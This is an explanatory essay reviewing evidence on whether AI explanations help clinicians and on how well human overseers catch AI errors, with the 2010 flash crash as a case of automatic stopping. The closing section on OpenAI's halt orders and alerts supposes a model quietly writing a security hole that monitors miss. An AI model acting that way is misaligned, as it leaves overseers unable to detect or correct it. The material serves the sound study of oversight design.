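Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed experiments with at least 30 health professionals each. Thirteen of the experiments measured whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. In others, explanations of wrong advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust.

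*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) seems to give a more favourable picture. Of the 51 medical imaging studies it covers, 34 directly measured decisions, and 23 of those reported an improvement. But 33 of the 51 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

In some of the successes, the benefit credited to explanations also includes the effect of the prediction itself. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The review counts the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results. But the prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of those six points, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant.

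Only six of the studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a wrong prediction. Explanations helped in two, did harm in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. In both studies where explanations helped, the researchers had designed the system to prevent clinicians from accepting predictions uncritically, in one case by presenting contrasting explanations.

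Whether explanations appear to help in an experiment can depend solely on the share of wrong predictions. Suppose a doctor makes yes-or-no decisions with a system's advice. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Persuasive explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%. If the system is right in 90 cases out of 100, the explanations increase her correct decisions from 78 to 85. If it is right in only 60, they reduce them from 72 to 70. The explanations change her behavior in the same way in both cases, but they lower her accuracy whenever the system is right less than two-thirds of the time. An experiment that reports only her overall accuracy would not show that the result depends on how often the system is right.

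Explanations also differ in how much they add to what a person already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably helped people recognize deceptive texts, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative in tone. In the tone experiment, the explanations added little relevant information to what people's own judgements already reflected. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, so that designers can choose explanations that supply the information people lack.

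In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write explanations that lead people to the right answer. Volunteers had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short text. Leading language models gave advice on which features of the text to look for, but no verdict. With this advice, 2,452 volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, close to guessing, although such models are good at the task themselves.

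Shu and colleagues used the volunteers' 21,263 decisions to train a program that predicts how people will respond to a text and its explanation. They then rewarded a language model for explanations that the program predicted would lead people to the correct answer. In a new randomized experiment, people who saw these explanations were right 63.7% of the time, at least eight percentage points more than with explanations from other training methods. This comparison shows that some explanations are much more useful than others, but it doesn't show how people would have done without an explanation.

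These explanations point to features of the text and don't describe how the model reached its verdict, so they can help people without being true accounts of the model. That also makes the technique easy to misuse. Shu and colleagues rewarded correct decisions, but a company could instead reward agreement with its product.

### False confidence

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should not require explanations for black boxes in medicine. Like Rudin, they object that a post-hoc explanation may not give the real reasons for an output. Users can come away with "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the black box better, and a simple explanation can make them overconfident. Changing a few pixels in an image may also produce a very different explanation, and a doctor will not know which to believe.

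*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls a related danger the "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations of wrong advice create unwarranted trust. The studies of wrong predictions show that this happens, and why asking users for their opinion of explanations is a poor test. In the imaging review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it, but more trust helps only when it is warranted.

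Defenders of explanations can reply that this evidence counts only against particular methods and uses. Explanations can apparently make people reconsider as well as reassure them. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training who were reading radiology reports. In tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, their judgement shifted to the right answer when they saw the explanation of the AI's mistake.

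The reply is a good one, and Babic and colleagues already accept part of it. They agree that researchers can use approximate explanations to form hypotheses and improve a system, because researchers then test those hypotheses. They also suggest letting users ask for a model's output on altered inputs, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. When a system decides who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they want a readable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Their objection is strongest against a general legal requirement for explanations, since a company could satisfy it with heatmaps that nobody had tested on doctors. They want regulators to rely more on clinical trials of how a device performs when its users operate it.

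### Which explanations have passed a test

The evidence that explanations help is strongest for developers, who have used heatmaps and internal features to find faults, then confirmed the faults by changing the input or the network. Rerunning the model confirms a counterfactual, so counterfactuals suit applicants who want to know what would have changed a decision. There is only partial evidence that written reasoning helps people who monitor a model, by giving them leads to investigate. Ordinary heatmaps have not been shown to help clinicians notice wrong predictions.

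A better experiment would randomly give clinicians a prediction alone, a prediction with its real explanation, or a prediction with a sham explanation. It would include wrong predictions and report their results separately. If real explanations worked no better than sham ones, any benefit would not come from their content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small trial of this idea. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons attached to recommended insulin doses without telling the doctor.

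Ten cases are far too few. With 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could measure the effect of adding heatmaps to biased predictions only to within about five percentage points, and halving that margin would take about 1,800 clinicians. Researchers would also eventually have to run the experiment in hospitals. In a study that Ud Din and colleagues include, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps during real work and did not change their diagnoses.

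A lender could run a similar experiment on the people it turns down. It could give half of them the usual list of main reasons and the other half the same list plus a counterfactual, then count how many in each group found a mistake in their file or got a loan within a year.

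## Whether people can notice and stop errors in time

Overseers can control a system only if they notice its errors in time to act. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and many similar rules assume that people with enough information and authority will do so. Hundreds of experiments bear on that assumption. Most compare how well people do a task with and without AI help.

### People and AI, apart and together

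Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Some experiments scored accuracy and others error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g. Leaving aside a small correction, it is

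g = (average of the combination − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI outscores about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the result depended on the task and on who was better at it:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
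|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (too few results to rule out zero) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. They cite a team that ran the same experiment on several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. So for every 100 reviews, people changed the AI's answer from right to wrong four more times than from wrong to right. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, so for every 100 pictures,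 people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes.

This is a problem for human oversight, since institutions often buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff. People can also make less accurate decisions by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with a chatbot scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors without one scored 74%. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

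Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The confidence intervals of the two reviews overlap, so this doesn't show that the loss has grown. The agents may have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments might explain that.

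Both reviews compare the human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that this comparison requires the right answers, which nobody has at the time of the decision. An average also gives every mistake in a task the same weight. A hospital might accept a few more ordinary mistakes from its doctors if they reliably caught the AI's most dangerous ones. To find out whether doctors catch those mistakes, researchers have to show them cases that the AI gets wrong.

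### Fourteen cancers that the AI missed

Researchers first described automation bias among people working with aviation systems. The bias can lead a person to follow a system's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested both in breast cancer screening. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 sets of mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they examined them again with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. Taib and colleagues had chosen many cases that the system got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked areas as suspicious in 14 healthy women.

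The AI system missed 14 cancers. The median reader found 71% of them without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that with AI, readers also paused on slightly fewer spots in these images, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47.

Some of the drop may have another cause, as the readers may have become more reluctant to flag anything. All ten worked without AI first, and in the second round they also cleared more of the healthy women whom the system had wrongly marked (39% instead of 21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers call the experiment a pilot and urge caution. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from the system.

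If the effect is real, a hospital can't treat the reader as an independent check. If its AI misses ten cancers a year, a reader who finds 71% of them leaves about three undetected, while one who finds 39% leaves about six. A hospital that tested the reader without the AI and assumed she would do as well with it would underestimate how many cancers go undetected.

Experience helps people catch AI errors, though not always enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the most experienced rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. But in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR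 angiography*, which had only nine readers, false alarms strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced readers cleared healthy scans.

Training people to be critical of AI doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on six invented patients. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors for three patients, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's.

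Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained errors for three of six patients. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But they depended on three more black boxes, and the traffic light could show green for a mistake that all three models shared.

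People may also behave differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a program could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot wholesale. The trial doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had made a serious mistake, because nobody planted one.

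### When oversight becomes an excuse

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

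Green argues that people mostly can't do what these documents expect of them. Police officers in London believed a face recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States did depart from an algorithm's advice, but often by detaining defendants it had recommended for release.

A rule that an employee must check an algorithm's results can reassure people even if it doesn't work. An agency can point to that employee to justify adopting a faulty algorithm it would otherwise have to repair or abandon, and can blame the employee if something goes wrong. Green's example is Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a face recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had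 admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

The chief could argue that a system is useful even if only one match in 25 is right, because detectives follow many leads that come to nothing. That defence works only if officers treat a match as a weak lead, and somebody would have to test whether they do.

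Green wants such tests before an agency adopts an algorithm. He calls his alternative institutional oversight, and it has two stages. The agency first has to justify the algorithm in writing. He would rule out some uses altogether, such as face recognition by police. For the rest, the decision depends on how much individual judgment the task needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved:

| | Task needs little individual judgment | Task needs much individual judgment |
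|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mainly the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it has to show by experiment that they can. Ideally, it would test members of the public first and then the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body then reviews the agency's report and can refuse permission to use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

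Green's view of overseers is somewhat too bleak. The bird experiment shows that people can correct many of a system's mistakes, and Green cites a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His proposal allows for such successes because it requires evidence in each case. Its weakness is that the review takes place before failures occur. Green would have agencies keep monitoring how staff use an approved algorithm, so his proposal still depends on someone noticing when the algorithm goes wrong.

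### A choice with one option

An overseer may also have too little to decide. Sterz and colleagues argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have the power and knowledge to change it. Faas, Uth and colleagues, including Sterz, studied how people feel when software narrows their choices in *Don't blame me* (2026).

Each of 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. Something went wrong in every flight, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Software greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The drone crashed in the last flight whatever participants did, and they then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they had been responsible.

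Participants with one option felt clearly less responsible than those with two, four or six options, and those three groups did not differ significantly. Participants with one option also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it, but they did not hold the developer more responsible.

These participants could still reject the one action offered, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Rejecting the action could not save the drone, so Faas and colleagues regard rejection as a pseudo-option, like the benefits clerk's button that released nothing.

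The group with one option also made better decisions than the others in the first nine flights, but the study's design guaranteed this. The software always left the correct action available, so anyone who accepted its only suggestion succeeded. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve decisions. The software therefore made the drone safer only when the person had nothing left to contribute, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require an overseer in such a case. If the software blocked the right action, the overseer could not prevent a crash.

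The experiment measured feelings in a simulation, and people can be responsible without feeling responsible. Still, employers should not expect overseers who can only click "confirm" to take much responsibility.

### Checking 82 answers in 20 minutes

Overseers who have a real choice may still do the wrong job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with a total of 12 people who had marked university tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check whether an AI system had marked 82 answers correctly, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

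Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they couldn't finish, and many felt frustrated or useless. Some then looked for the answers where checking mattered most, such as those given no points or full points, or answers on tests that a student had narrowly failed. One participant who focused on saving students from failing unfairly had a better experience than the rest of the group.

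The participants wanted a clear idea of their role, some insight into how the AI worked, a task that mattered, and contact with other people doing it. They then sketched screens that would help. Several groups put the doubtful answers first. Two groups left out the "accept" button for each answer because it tempted them to mark everything again. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design into a list of 12 points for designers to consider, including variety in the work and freedom to choose which cases to review.

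Nobody measured whether the new screens would help people catch more errors. Sorting answers by the AI's confidence would hide those it marked wrongly with high confidence, so an overseer should also check some at random. One group wanted the AI to appear as a friendly penguin, which might make the work more pleasant but the overseer less critical. The workshops do show that an employer can't just tell an expert to oversee a machine and expect her to know how.

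### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Some failures happen too fast for any overseer to stop in time. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated this "flash crash". Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces it largely to a program that one firm used to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index.

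According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For instance, if such trading doubled the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program would sell 18,000 in the next minute instead of 9,000, even though no new buyers had appeared.

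By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to the regulators' staff, in the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds at 2:45:28. Selling pressure eased, more buyers came in, and prices stabilized when trading resumed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program that had caused the trouble kept selling until 2:51. By then the market was rising.

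A five-second pause halted the fall, but the regulators took almost five months to publish their final explanation. Twelve days after the crash, they released 151 pages of preliminary findings with six working hypotheses, which Euromoney's *FX comment* found "not very illuminating". Their final report appeared on 30 September.

These were conventional trading algorithms whose rules their owners could read, not models that had learned from data. But the safeguard reacted only to the market, so it would have worked the same way if neural networks had done the trading. A safeguard can stop a failing system without anyone knowing why it is failing, as long as someone has defined failure in advance.

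The definition of when to stop trading has to cover the right markets. The pause applied to the E-Mini, but a second crisis began in individual shares at about the same time. In June the SEC approved a rule for individual shares too. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it required exchanges to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

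Stopping also has to be safe. Traders lose little if they wait five seconds, but the Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane caused a crash. A benefits office that switched off its model and froze every claim would leave people without money, so it needs staff who can take over the claims.

With such staff, the office could copy the exchange's safeguard. Each week, clerks could check 200 randomly chosen stopped payments without seeing the model's scores, which might influence their judgment. If more than ten of the stops proved wrong, the office would return to assessing claims by hand. If the true share of wrong stops is 2%, this rule raises a false alarm in fewer than one week in 100. If a faulty update raises the share to 10%, the rule has about a 99% chance of catching it in the first week, even if nobody knows what the update changed. But the rule would miss a fault that affects only a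 few people, such as flood victims with insurance payouts.

### Who gives the order

AI companies are building ways to stop their own models quickly. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is slow by the standards of a stock exchange, where Knight Capital's faulty trading program would have made about 52,000 trades in that time.

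The 35 seconds start only when the order comes. OpenAI was already strengthening its monitoring when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a process that triggers a security alert if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the exchange's safeguard, this rule doesn't require anyone to explain the problem before the process stops. But 30 minutes is about 50 times as long as the 35 seconds, and a fast system can do a lot of damage in that time.

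The rule also depends on an alert. An exchange can define failure as a sudden change in price, which its computers can measure continuously. Nobody has an equally simple measure for detecting a security hole that a model quietly writes into a program. If the monitors miss it, OpenAI's staff get no warning, like the mammogram readers whose screens showed no mark, and they have no reason to give the order.
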